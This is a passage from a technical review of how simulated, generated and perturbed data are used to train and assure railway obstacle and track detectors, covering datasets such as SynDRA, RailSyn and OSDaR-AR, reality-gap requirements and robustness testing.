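| Real training images | From 15 to 250 | Various numbers, up to several thousand |
| Simulated images added | 200 | 200 |
| Real test images | 5,000 from RailSem19 | 465 from OSDaR23 |
| Runs per setting | 3 | 5 |
| Result | Clear benefit with 15 or 25 real images, little with 50 | Benefit with fewer than about 2,000 real images |

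In the first experiment, simulated images added little once there were 50 labelled photographs, so a developer with 25 could label another 25 instead of using the simulator. In the second, whose task was very close to the track detector's, simulated images kept helping as many more labelled photographs were added, and they also made the results more consistent between runs.

The real training images probably explain the difference. In the first experiment, the training and test images came from the same varied collection, so even a small sample was representative. In the second, the networks trained on RailSem19, which contains scenes from many countries and camera positions, and were tested on OSDaR23. D'Amico and colleagues point out that their simulated images look more like OSDaR23 than RailSem19 does. Simulation seems most useful when the available real images don't come from the line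 the train will run on, as is common for a railway company starting out.

All 200 simulated images in the first experiment showed a sunny morning. The SynDRA dataset also includes rain and fog, but D'Amico and colleagues left a fuller analysis of them to future work. The variety of simulated images also depends on how many different scenes people have built. Taking more than 50 images from each of the four areas produced many near-repetitions and increased the risk that the network would learn the peculiarities of the simulation.

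### Lidar detection from simulation and from roads

Diaz and colleagues extended SynDRA with lidar data and obstacles at seven virtual level crossings and a station. They compared the simulation with Waymo, a dataset recorded by self-driving cars. For training, they had 4,838 scans from the simulation, about 158,000 from Waymo and only 778 from OSDaR23.

They trained the same type of lidar detector on different combinations of these datasets. To combine them, software first cut regions containing at least one labelled object out of the simulated or road scans and inserted them into real railway scans. In a second stage, it mixed pairs of railway scans. The table gives average precision (0 to 100) on the 160 scans in the OSDaR23 test set. The column headings give the required 3D IoU.

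| Training data | Cars, IoU 0.7 | Cars, IoU 0.5 | People, IoU 0.5 | People, IoU 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Road only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real railway only | 20.7 | 48.3 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Real railway and simulation | 1.7 | 66.3 | 29.6 | 54.7 |
| Real railway and road | 1.6 | 69.8 | 32.9 | 63.7 |
| All three | 0.7 | 59.6 | 35.7 | 70.4 |

The detector trained on road data was better at finding people than its score of zero suggests. When Diaz and colleagues compared the boxes from above, ignoring height, it scored 35.4 for people at the lowest threshold. It had found many of them but placed the boxes at the wrong height or made them too tall or too short. The detector trained on simulation scored only 0.7 by the same measure, so it had hardly found anyone.

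Simulated scans and road scans each helped when added to the real railway scans. These detectors used the whole OSDaR23 training set, so the results show that simulation can supplement real railway data but not that it can replace any of it. Road data helped more than simulation on most measures. Diaz and colleagues attribute this to the richer variety of real recordings, but there were also over 30 times as many road scans as simulated ones, and the experiment does not separate the effects of realism and quantity.

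Some of the gain may also come from the cutting and pasting itself, since Diaz and colleagues did not try the technique with railway scans alone. The combined detectors also trained for twice as long as the one with only railway data. The longer training cannot explain all of the gain, because halfway through, after equal training, the detector that used simulation already scored 57.3 for cars at an IoU of 0.5, compared with 48.3 for the railway-only detector.

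At the strictest threshold, all three combinations made the detector much worse, and its scores for cars fell from 20.7 to below 2. The errors are again mostly vertical, since the scores for cars viewed from above are all between 85 and 88 at the same threshold. The loss is less serious than it looks because a train mainly needs to know whether the car is on the track.

The tests covered distances of up to 216 metres, within which a train braking at 1 m/s² can stop from only about 75 km/h.

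### What do generated images add?

Hao and colleagues started with 398 real images of foreign objects on or near railway tracks and added between 100 and 500 generated images. Their system, RailSyn, addresses three faults they had found in earlier images. One part learns what railways and obstacles look like, an AI agent plans where the obstacle should touch the track or overhead line, and a final step blends the obstacle's outline into the background.

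They trained nine detectors and tested them on 102 other real images. The scores are mAP (0 to 100), averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Detector | Real images only | Best score, with number of generated images | With 500 generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM | 46.2 | 49.1 (500) | 49.1 |
| YOLO11 | 39.6 | 42.4 (300) | 41.6 |
| YOLO12 | 37.6 | 42.5 (100) | 39.0 |
| YOLO13 | 35.2 | 37.1 (300) | 35.5 |
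| YOLO26 | 45.0 | 49.3 (500) | 49.3 |
| Gold-YOLO | 37.6 | 41.9 (200) | 41.5 |
| DETR | 47.1 | 49.1 (500) | 49.1 |
| RT-DETR | 47.1 | 49.3 (400) | 48.9 |
| DINO | 42.2 | 44.2 (400) | 43.3 |

Every detector improved with some number of generated images. The average gain was 3.0 points, but this overstates the benefit because each detector's best number of images was chosen using the test results. When every detector received the same number of generated images, the average gain was 1.4 points with 100 images, 1.6 with 200 or 300, 1.2 with 400 and 2.2 with 500, so more images did not reliably help. In six of the 45 combinations of detector and image count, the detector did worse than with real images alone. YOLO12, for example, gained 4.9 points with 100 generated images but lost 1.6 with 400. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were only 102 test images.

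Some of the benefit of RailSyn may come simply from having more training images, at least for DEIM. Hao and colleagues also added 500 ordinary photographs unrelated to railways. DEIM gained 1.5 points from them, about half of what it gained from RailSyn, while YOLO11 lost 3.7 points. RailSyn still gave the best result of all the image pools for both detectors.

Hao and colleagues also tried to measure directly what the generated images add. A large vision-language model converts each image into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates that place similar images close together. Their software uses the distances between real images to estimate which regions the real set covers thinly, then calculates how much of those regions the generated images fill. Even the full system filled only 13.64%.

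It is unclear whether filling these gaps improves a detector. Hao and colleagues compared only six versions of their generator, and the correlations in their text differ from those in their table. Standard measures of image realism were also a poor guide, since incomplete versions of the system scored better on them than the complete version, which gave the best detector scores. A better realism score therefore does not necessarily mean better training data.

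### Virtual obstacles in real recordings

Nesti and colleagues built the OSDaR-AR dataset by adding virtual obstacles to the three OSDaR23 sequences in which the train moves for 100 frames. Each sequence appears six times, with a different obstacle each time: a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant. The dataset has 18 sequences and 1,800 frames, with images from two front cameras and matching lidar data.

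For each sequence, they merged the lidar scans into one three-dimensional map and built a simple virtual copy of the track, platforms and poles. They placed the obstacle in this copy, rendered it from the real camera's position, matched its brightness to the recording and blurred it slightly. They also altered the lidar data where the obstacle would have blocked the laser. This last step is approximate because OSDaR23 combines data from six lidars without giving their individual positions.

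The main difficulty was finding the camera's position. The satellite and inertial data in OSDaR23 sometimes place the train beside the track, so Nesti and colleagues tried two alternatives. One calculates the train's movement from successive lidar scans, and the other shifts the recorded positions onto the track visible in the lidar map. To compare them, they chose a recognisable point in each sequence, such as the top of a pole, and measured how far its virtual counterpart was from the real one. The average errors in pixels were:

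| Sequence | Camera | Recorded position | Position from lidar | Position shifted to track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire site | Standard | 81.3 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Fire site | High-resolution | 89.0 | 56.8 | 22.0 |
| Bergedorf station | Standard | 63.7 | 43.9 | 60.1 |
| Bergedorf station | High-resolution | 77.9 | 92.5 | 77.0 |
| Klein Flottbek station | Standard | 49.3 | 43.6 | 42.0 |
| Klein Flottbek station | High-resolution | 31.4 | 20.9 | 18.9 |

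These errors can be large enough to make a label wrong. If a person 1.8 metres tall takes up 40 pixels, a sideways error of 40 pixels moves them 1.8 metres, from the middle of the track to outside the rails. The image would then show a person beside the track, labelled as being on it. Some of the measured error comes from marking the reference points by hand. Developers can use the measurements to shift the obstacle back towards its proper place.

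Nesti and colleagues also report jitter, the change in the size of the error from one frame to the next, which averaged 1.3 to 5.9 pixels with the shifted positions. This measure ignores direction, so an obstacle that jumped from 20 pixels left of its proper place to 20 pixels right would have a jitter of zero.

The OSDaR-AR paper reports no tests of a detector on the dataset, so it provides no evidence about how these errors affect training or testing. OSDaR-AR would also be a small test set. A perfect score on all 18 sequences would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of no better than about 15% at 95% confidence, and that calculation treats the sequences as independent even though they share three backgrounds.

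### The European data factory

In the European project R2DATO, Deutsche Bahn (DB) and the French railway company SNCF are developing a "data factory", a shared system for collecting, simulating and labelling railway data. Neumaier, Garcia Olivares and colleagues (2025), in *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory*, describe its first simulations, set on a suburban line in Hamburg. They used accident reports, including notes by French train drivers, to help choose obstacles, and simulated four of them: a van, a supermarket trolley, a rock and a stack of pallets.

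Each simulation lasts 30 seconds, and the obstacles don't move. The team left rain and fog for later work. A single recording took up about 24 gigabytes, and to keep the simulation running smoothly, the team reduced the camera images from 2,896 × 1,876 to 1,544 × 1,032 pixels. This makes obstacles about half as tall in pixels, which is a disadvantage when training a system to find small objects far away.

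SNCF separately tested networks that make simulated images look more like photographs or add snow and fog. Models that transform whole videos gave the best results, but limited computing power restricted the videos to eight seconds. SNCF tried an obstacle detector on some of them, but this gave only a rough impression, and it published no scores.

Neumaier and colleagues call the simulated data a "reliable substitute for real-world data", but in the same document they list checking them against real data as future work. None of the project's results so far show that the simulated data are reliable, though they may turn out to be.

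The project has so far trained its detectors on real images. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) took a detector trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on OSDaR23 and, separately, on the Görlitz images. On new railway recordings, the original detector found no trains. After the railway training, it could detect trains but was slightly worse at detecting people. The recordings contained only two bicycles, and the team suggests using synthetic data to address such shortages in future.

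In June 2026 the project released a dataset with both real and simulated parts, which *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) describes as a prototype. The dataset's initial benchmark uses the real images from DB.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on it

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses of synthetic data. As an "enabler", it adds variety to the training set. As a "probe", it lets researchers change one condition at a time, such as the weather, and see when a detector begins to fail. Probing matters most for an assurance case, which has to cover encounters that nobody can safely stage.

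The published scores from SynDRA, its lidar extension and RailSyn measure how useful synthetic data are for training. The researchers tested every detector on real recordings, so they did not have to assume that the synthetic data were realistic. If simulated training images are poor, the detector does not improve or gets worse, as YOLO12 did, and a test on real recordings reveals this, whereas a test on synthetic images might not.

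A synthetic test can overestimate or underestimate how well a detector will work on a real railway. Noise-free lidar and sharp outlines probably make obstacles easier to find than in reality, while placing pedestrians twice as far away makes them harder to find. A detector trained on pasted obstacles might learn to recognise the pasted edges. It would then do well on a test with more pasted obstacles but miss a real one.

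To show that a synthetic test predicts real performance, researchers would have to test the same detectors on real scenes and on synthetic versions of those scenes, then check whether the detectors fail in the same places. None of these railway studies did this. Diaz and colleagues set aside 672 simulated scans for testing but published results only for real scans, so it is unknown whether their simulation-trained detector worked even on simulated data.

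DB already has some of what such a comparison requires. Its team recreated a real recording of a bridge in Hamburg in simulation, with the same time of day and winter sun. They could run the same detector on the real and simulated versions, at least for ordinary objects such as masts and platforms. SNCF proposes a similar comparison between real, simulated and transformed images, but has not yet published one.

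## Can an assurance case show that the reality gap is harmless?

The use of synthetic test images needs a separate justification, because their results are meant to stand in for results on real images. LAISC sets two requirements for this purpose. A detector can meet both and still do much worse in real fog than in simulated fog. The requirements also can't be checked for the hazards that developers most need to simulate.

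### The two requirements in LAISC

Schnitzer and colleagues describe the reality gap as a shift between two sets of images, one real and one synthetic. They rule out comparing the images pixel by pixel, since image data have too many dimensions. Instead, they compare what the network does with each set:

| Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| G2.1: the network performs about equally well, on average, on real and synthetic images | VR2.1: the difference in mIoU is at most a set amount |
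| G2.2: the network perceives real and synthetic images in a similar way | VR2.2: the distance between the distributions of neural activation patterns is at most a set amount |

Activation patterns are records of what happens inside the network as it processes an image. Schnitzer and colleagues added G2.2 because a comparison of scores depends heavily on which images are in the two sets. They treat the synthetic data as questionable if the patterns differ too much, even if the scores agree. Adding a second kind of evidence is sensible, but VR2.2 uses the same two sets of images, so its result still depends on which images they contain.

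### How an average can hide a failure in fog

In this invented example, 80% of the images in each set show clear weather and 20% show fog:

| Condition | mIoU on real images | mIoU on synthetic images | Synthetic minus real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| Fog | 0.60 | 0.84 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |

The real average is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84, exactly equal to the synthetic average. The detector therefore meets VR2.1 however strict the threshold is, even though the synthetic test overstates its performance in fog by 0.24. This could happen if the simulator draws fog as a thin, even haze that leaves the rails visible.

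Schnitzer and colleagues do warn that the two sets must be similar in other respects, such as the share of images with certain weather or objects. Without this, even a perfect simulator could fail. If it reproduced the real scores of 0.90 and 0.60 but half of its images were foggy, the synthetic average would be 0.75, and the gap of 0.09 would come entirely from the mix. But matching the mix does not solve the problem in the table, where both sets already have the same share of fog. The developers have to compare the scores separately for every condition *c* in the operational design domain:

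mIoU on synthetic images in *c* − mIoU on real images in *c* ≤ ε

With a limit of 0.05, the synthetic data now fail in fog. This version drops the absolute value in VR2.1 because only an overstated score is dangerous. A synthetic test that is harder than reality, like the one in clear weather, may create extra work for the developers but does not make the train less safe.

A score for fog is still an average over many foggy scenes. If a detector misses the person in 10 of 100 real scenes and in 10 of 100 synthetic ones, the miss rates are equal, but the simulation may have predicted none of the real failures. Only a test that pairs each real recording with a synthetic copy of the same scene would reveal this. If the real and synthetic failures occur in different scenes, the detector's results will differ in 20 of the 100 pairs.

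The size of the reality gap also depends on which score is used. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) tested an object detector that had trained only on synthetic images. Its recall fell from 98.5% on synthetic images to 75.5% on real ones, so it missed about one in four real objects, while its precision fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%. Recall is more important than precision for obstacle detection.

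### What happens when the scenes match

In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) took 90 real images from KITTI, a dataset for self-driving cars, and used three methods to turn each into a synthetic version with the same content. They then ran three object detectors on every pair and counted the safety-relevant objects that a detector found in one version but not in the other. The dangerous case is an object that the detector misses in the real image but finds in the synthetic one, because a virtual test would not reveal that failure.

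The number of disagreements, counting both directions, ranged from 105 to 592 across the nine combinations of detector and method, so even the best combination had more than one per image. These figures are for the best settings of contrast, brightness and sharpness that the researchers found. Adjusting these settings helped only modestly, for example reducing disagreements from 123 at the worst settings to 105.

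The best settings also differed between detectors, so the reality gap depends on the network as well as the images. Developers who retrain their detector therefore have to repeat the comparison. For a train, they would also have to change what counts as safety-relevant, because Cheng and colleagues ignored objects that looked small.

### From neurons to a distance

VR2.2 requires no labels, because it compares activations instead of scores. Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. For measures of the distance between two sets of activations, Schnitzer and colleagues refer to Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, among others. Their approach works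 as follows:

1. The developers choose a layer of the network, run both sets of images through it and record the activation of each neuron for each image.
2. They divide the range of activations into bins and count how many images fall into each bin. This gives every neuron one histogram for the real images and one for the synthetic images.
3. They convert the counts into shares, so that the two sets can be of different sizes.
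4. They compare the shares bin by bin.

For a single neuron and ten images of each kind, the result might be:

| Activation | Share of real images | Share of synthetic images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

One of their measures sets a limit on the difference in every bin of every neuron. The largest difference here is 0.3, so the synthetic images would fail if the limit were 0.1. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which combines all the bins into one number:

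0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.26

It is zero when the two histograms are identical, and it breaks down if a bin contains real images but no synthetic ones.

A strict limit requires a lot of data. Cheng and colleagues set the limit at 0.01 in their experiment, but two random samples from the same source will often differ by more than that. For a bin that holds half the images, each sample needs about 19,000 independent images to keep the chance difference below 0.01 in 95% of comparisons. Frames from the same video sequence are not independent, so the 45 sequences of OSDaR23 are far too few.

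### Why similar activations are weak evidence

Activations can differ for harmless reasons. If every simulated image has the same cloudless sky, neurons that respond to clouds will have very different histograms on real images, even though the network may ignore the sky when it marks the track. Useful data would then fail VR2.2.

Comparing histograms can also miss a real difference, which is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose one neuron responds to the left rail and another to the right. In half the real images both are active, and in the other half neither is. In each synthetic image exactly one is active, and each neuron is active in half of the images. Each neuron is then active in 50% of the images in both sets, so the histograms match exactly, but no combination of activations occurs in both sets. Comparing combinations would reveal the difference, but the number of possible combinations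 doubles with every neuron that can be on or off.

Even a complete match would not be enough. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample. Applied to the track detector, the network would reduce each image patch to a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers spread evenly over that range in both the synthetic and the real images. Track would produce the numbers above 0.5 in the synthetic images but those below 0.5 in the real ones. The distributions are then identical, but any rule that is right about every synthetic patch is wrong about every real one. For any rule based on these numbers, the error rates on synthetic and real patches add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other.

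This is an extreme case, built to prove a point. Checking VR2.1 on labelled real images would expose it at once. But VR2.2 would be most useful when the real images have no labels, because VR2.1 cannot be checked without them.

### Does the network use the same evidence?

A more recent approach compares only the parts of the image that determine the output. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) point out that a network can give the same answer on a real scene and its synthetic copy, but for different reasons. A track detector might follow the rails in the real image and a row of masts in the simulated one. Comparing all the network's activations can miss this, because many of them don't affect the output.

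Their software searches for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's output. The changed pixels form a map of the evidence that the output depended on. The software makes one map for the real scene and one for the synthetic copy, reduces both to a grid of 16 by 16 cells and calculates the difference. *C-DFF* (2026) adds a breakdown by type of object, so developers can see whether, say, road signs or buildings account for the mismatch.

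*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test, using 96 matched street scenes, ten image generators and three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. Out of 2,880 comparisons, 426 (14.8%) combined a relatively faithful image and similar output with a relatively large difference in decisive evidence. The figure would have been 13.5% if the difference in evidence were unrelated to image fidelity and output similarity. Agreement on the output was therefore almost no guide to agreement on the evidence. The distance between the network's internal activations also correlated only weakly with the difference in evidence (at most 0.20 for any of the networks). That weak correlation counts against VR2.2, although the experiment compared activations scene by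 scene and not as histograms.

Safaei and colleagues tested whether their measure responds to a real change of evidence. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the answer from a small patch in the corner of the image, while another copy continued to use the road. Both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output, but the measured difference in evidence was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch. A similar check did not work for the other two networks.

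The measure also depends on how the software finds the decisive pixels. When the researchers switched to another standard method, the two sets of results agreed well for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The 2025 paper had reported that developers could use the measure to improve a generator, but the stricter 2026 test found no significant improvement. Safaei and colleagues conclude that a large mismatch is a reason to reject or examine a simulation, but that a small one is not evidence that its safety results carry over to reality.

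### Hazards with no real data

All these comparisons require real images, but developers want synthetic data for scenes they cannot record, such as a child on the track in fog in front of an approaching train. To show that the simulation of this scene is realistic enough, they need real recordings of it, and if they had enough of those, they would not need the simulation. They can therefore measure the reality gap only for scenes they can record, where it matters least.

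The new measure of decisive evidence has the same limitation. Safaei and colleagues write that it is best suited to simulations that copy a real scene. If developers add a hazard or change the weather, there is no real image to match, so they can check only whether the network's evidence stays reasonably stable as the scene changes.

Developers can measure the gap where they have both real and simulated data and extrapolate from there, assuming that it is similar elsewhere. Suppose the detector's miss rate is one percentage point higher in reality than in simulation for people in clear weather, and two points higher for signal masts in fog. The difference for people in fog would be three points if the effects add up, but they may not. A mast is tall and stands in a predictable place, while a person in grey clothes might disappear in real fog but remain visible in simulated haze.

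Cheng and colleagues call it a crucial assumption that findings from matched scenes also apply to scenes without real data, and they left testing it to future work. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a theoretical example in which transfer to a new domain is impossible unless the domains overlap or some further assumption holds. An assurance case can still use extrapolation if it states the assumption and provides evidence for it. Developers could set aside a condition for which they have real data, predict its gap from the other conditions and check the prediction. The 2026 study included a similar small-scale test, which repeated the analysis on 60 scenes that the generators had not trained on. The main pattern held, but the new scenes came from the same dataset.

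**Staged scenes.** A more direct solution is to stage some of the missing scenes on a test track, with dummies in place of people, and to recreate each one in simulation. This provides real data for at least part of the dangerous territory. It also allows a calculation like the one for wrong labels. Whenever the detector misses a real obstacle, it either misses the synthetic copy too or finds it, in which case the synthetic test has hidden the failure. Therefore:

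real miss rate ≤ synthetic miss rate + rate of hidden misses

To stay within safe.trAIn's target of 1%, the developers might allow 0.5% for the synthetic miss rate and 0.5% for hidden misses. They can easily generate enough synthetic encounters to test the first rate. But showing with 95% confidence that hidden misses occur in at most 0.5% of scenes takes 598 staged pairs with no hidden miss. Testing the detector directly against the 1% target, at the same confidence, takes only 299 real encounters with no miss.

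Pairing therefore saves no real tests in the conditions where the developers stage the scenes. It can save tests only if the result also applies to other conditions. Testing ten conditions separately would require 2,990 real encounters, so 598 pairs that covered all ten would save 80% of them, but this assumes that the gap is similar in all ten conditions. Staging also has practical limits, since developers cannot schedule fog, and a dummy does not look or move exactly like a child.

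Other methods try to predict how well a network will do on new, unlabelled images. The 2023 paper on activations was written for this purpose. Its method removes images from a labelled test set until the histograms match those recorded in operation, then recalculates the score on the rest. In the fog example, the real test set might have 80 clear images and 20 foggy ones. If half the images in operation are foggy, the method would ideally remove 60 of the clear test images, and the estimated mIoU would fall from 0.84 to 0.75.

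The method works only if the test set already contains foggy images, because it removes images and cannot add them. Cheng and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits. In most runs, removing images brought the mix of digits in the test set closer to the mix in operation. Cheng and colleagues did not report whether the estimated performance was correct.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues use the network's confidence instead (*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, 2022). If a network classifies 90% of its labelled test images correctly, they find the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 90% of the test images. If its confidence exceeds that threshold on only 65% of the new images, they predict an accuracy of 65%. In their experiments, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But they proved that no such method can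 work for every kind of change in the data. The new images alone do not determine the correct labels, so every estimate depends on an assumption about how the new data differ from the old.

A common assumption is that the right answer for a given image stays the same and that the new images lie within the range the old ones covered. The first part is reasonable for a track detector, since what counts as a rail does not change from line to line. The second part fails for a hazard that the real data do not include. Methods that rely on this assumption also need real images, even if unlabelled. Trains can collect plenty of foggy footage in ordinary service, so these methods might help with weather, but they cannot help with children on the track.

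### What safe.trAIn could not demonstrate

Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn, the project that produced these requirements, had ways to measure the reality gap and a theoretical argument for dealing with it, but could not demonstrate that the concern was absent. They knew of no publication that had sufficiently demonstrated this. They considered existing methods adequate for many of the other concerns, including lack of robustness, even though robustness tests often rely on artificially altered images.

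More research may not remove that doubt entirely. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the reality gap may be impossible to close completely, because some real-world variation is too unpredictable to model in advance. They also cite work in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends found in real ones. This helps a developer who wants to know whether fog or darkness affects a detector more, but it does not provide a failure rate.

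For now, an assurance case should give more weight to a failure in a synthetic test than to a success. If the detector misses a simulated child in fog, the developers have good reason to investigate and, if possible, to stage the scene physically. They should not count a detection of the simulated child as one of the 299 successes.

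## How is robustness to weather, light and sensor faults specified and tested?

Developers particularly need synthetic images to test a detector in fog, in darkness or with a dirty lens, because ordinary recordings contain so few such scenes. Before making any, they have to specify the conditions, their severity and the score the track detector must reach in each, because the standard definition of robustness is too broad to test. ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by Schnitzer and colleagues, calls an AI system robust if it maintains its intended level of performance "under any circumstances", and no test could cover every circumstance.

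Requiring a detector to "maintain" its performance can also favour the worse detector. Suppose one detector has an mIoU of 0.95 in clear weather and 0.75 in heavy rain, while another has 0.70 in both. The second maintains its performance, but the first scores higher in both conditions. A safety requirement should therefore set a minimum score for each condition, as LAISC does, not a maximum drop.

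### From the ODD to a list of conditions

Schnitzer and colleagues assume that the operational design domain (ODD) is already properly defined and derive six kinds of condition from it. The examples and quantities in this table illustrate what the developers would still have to add:

| Condition | Example for a front camera | Quantity to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Grainy images at dusk | Strength of the noise |
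| Adverse light | Low sun, darkness, a tunnel exit | Range of brightness |
| External sensor factors | Dust, droplets or a defect on the lens | Share of the lens affected |
| Adverse weather | Fog, heavy rain, snow | Visibility in metres, rainfall per hour |
| Partial occlusion | A bush in front of one rail | Share of the track hidden |
| Geometric change | A camera knocked out of line | Angle and shift |

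Numbers like these are easier to set in a factory. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the example of a system that inspects welds. The system's ODD allows the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted by up to 5 millimetres. A factory can enforce these limits, but a railway can't control fog. The train must instead detect when the fog is too thick and slow down or stop, which requires an onboard monitor.

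The list covers degraded images but not the complete loss of a sensor, which researchers on self-driving cars do test for. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), the simulated faults include a lidar that delivers no data, a lidar that has lost part of its field of view or some of its beams, and a camera that has gone black. A track detector that uses a single camera image cannot be robust to a black image, so the surrounding system has to handle that fault.

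### Three goals and a threshold for each condition

Schnitzer and colleagues divide the concern "lack of robustness" into three goals:

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1: robustness to deliberate attacks is not relevant to this use | VR3.1: a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways approves an argument for this | Written argument |
| G3.2: the track detector is robust enough in the adverse conditions in the ODD | VR3.2: its score reaches a set value in every condition | Tests on altered images |
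| G3.3: a search has found no unknown weaknesses | VR3.3: its score on the images from the search reaches a set value | Counterfactual analysis |

VR3.2 requires PI(*D*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ for every condition *i*, where *D*ᵢ is the set of test images for that condition, PI is the performance indicator (mIoU for the track detector), and *v*ᵢ is the threshold. The detector has to pass every condition separately, so a good score in sunshine can't make up for a bad one in fog.

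The threshold should take into account how likely and how severe the condition is. Likelihood alone would give strange results. Suppose 90% of encounters with obstacles happen in clear weather, 8% in rain and 2% in fog, and perception fails in 0.5% of those in clear weather and 1% of those in rain. It could then fail in as many as 23.5% of those in fog and still meet safe.trAIn's overall target of 1%:

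0.90 × 0.5% + 0.08 × 1% + 0.02 × 23.5% = 1%

Nearly one in four people on a foggy track would go undetected. The team therefore also needs a threshold for each condition, based on the likely harm. For example, if the operating rules make trains run slowly in fog, a train doesn't need to see as far ahead and a collision does less damage, so a lower threshold might be acceptable.

This calculation uses failure rates, whereas VR3.2 uses mIoU, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a literature review that found no widely accepted metric linking railway safety requirements to the work of AI developers. A team can decide that fog needs a stricter mIoU threshold than light rain, but it cannot calculate whether that threshold should be 0.75 or 0.85.

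### How to build a perturbation test

Schnitzer and colleagues propose making the test images by altering, or perturbing, real images taken in good conditions. For fog, the test could work as follows:

1. The developers take labelled images in clear weather that the network did not see in training, and measure its mIoU on them.
2. They choose a program that adds fog, with a setting for its density.
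3. They make a copy of every image at each of several densities, including the densest fog in the ODD. The track has not moved, so the old labels still apply.
4. They run the detector on each set, repeat this with different random versions of the fog, and plot the mIoU against the density.

Reusing the labels saves a lot of work, but some conditions need extra care. If the developers rotate an image, they have to rotate the mask too. If they cover part of the track, the labelling guide has to specify whether hidden track still counts as track. In very dense fog, the label may include track that nobody could see in the image. Keeping the label is right because the train still needs information about that track, but a low score then reflects the limits of the camera as well as the network.

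Here is an invented result for an ODD that includes fog with visibility down to 200 metres, with a threshold of 0.75:

| Visibility | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 |
| 1,000 m | 0.88 |
| 500 m | 0.84 |
| 200 m | 0.70 |
| 100 m (outside the ODD) | 0.45 |

The detector fails at 200 metres. By linear interpolation, its score falls below 0.75 at a visibility of about 310 metres, so the developers could either improve the detector or restrict the ODD to thinner fog. But its average score over the four levels inside the ODD is 0.83, which would pass easily. VR3.2 has only one image set per condition, so a team could meet it by including plenty of thin-fog images. Applying the threshold at every level would be safer. The last row shows how sharply performance drops if the fog is thicker than planned.

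Published tests usually have numbered severity levels, not physical units. *Robo3D* (2023), which tests lidar networks, has three levels per disturbance. A widely used set of camera-image tests has five, and researchers often pick the middle one because they find the first too weak and the last too strong. That is reasonable for comparing networks, but an assurance case can't leave out a level because it is too hard. The ODD has to determine the level, but "level 3 fog" does not correspond to any visibility in metres.

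Developers should test intermediate levels as well as the most extreme one. In *SenseWeather* (2026), a set of tests for robots, stronger simulated weather made the camera images almost steadily worse but did not reliably make the perception tasks harder.

If a train has several sensors, a robustness test must alter their data consistently. In the self-driving car tests mentioned above, simulated fog alters the camera image, removes lidar points depending on their distance, and weakens the remaining signals. Rain removes lidar points at random and shifts others slightly. Snow adds false points. Darkness affects only the camera. The researchers generated three random versions of every setting so that the result would not depend on a single draw.

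Testing one condition at a time misses combinations, such as fog with droplets on the lens. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated drive towards a stop sign partly covered by a tree, in several kinds of extreme weather at once. The networks disagreed strongly for most of the approach, and when they agreed at one point, it was on a very low confidence that there was a sign. Six conditions at three levels each give 18 single tests, 135 pairs and 4,095 combinations altogether. Computers can run that many tests on altered images, but it is harder to set thresholds for them and decide which combinations actually occur on the line.

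### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

An altered photograph is a synthetic image, so perturbation tests are also subject to the reality gap. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to justify these images in the same way as other synthetic data, which nobody has yet done convincingly for a driverless train.

Street scenes provide some evidence on how large the problem is. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested each one twice. One test used Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of artificial disturbance at the middle severity level. The other used ACDC, a collection of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. If artificial disturbances are a good substitute, the networks that do well on one test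 should also do well on the other. The correlations were:

| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, averaged | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

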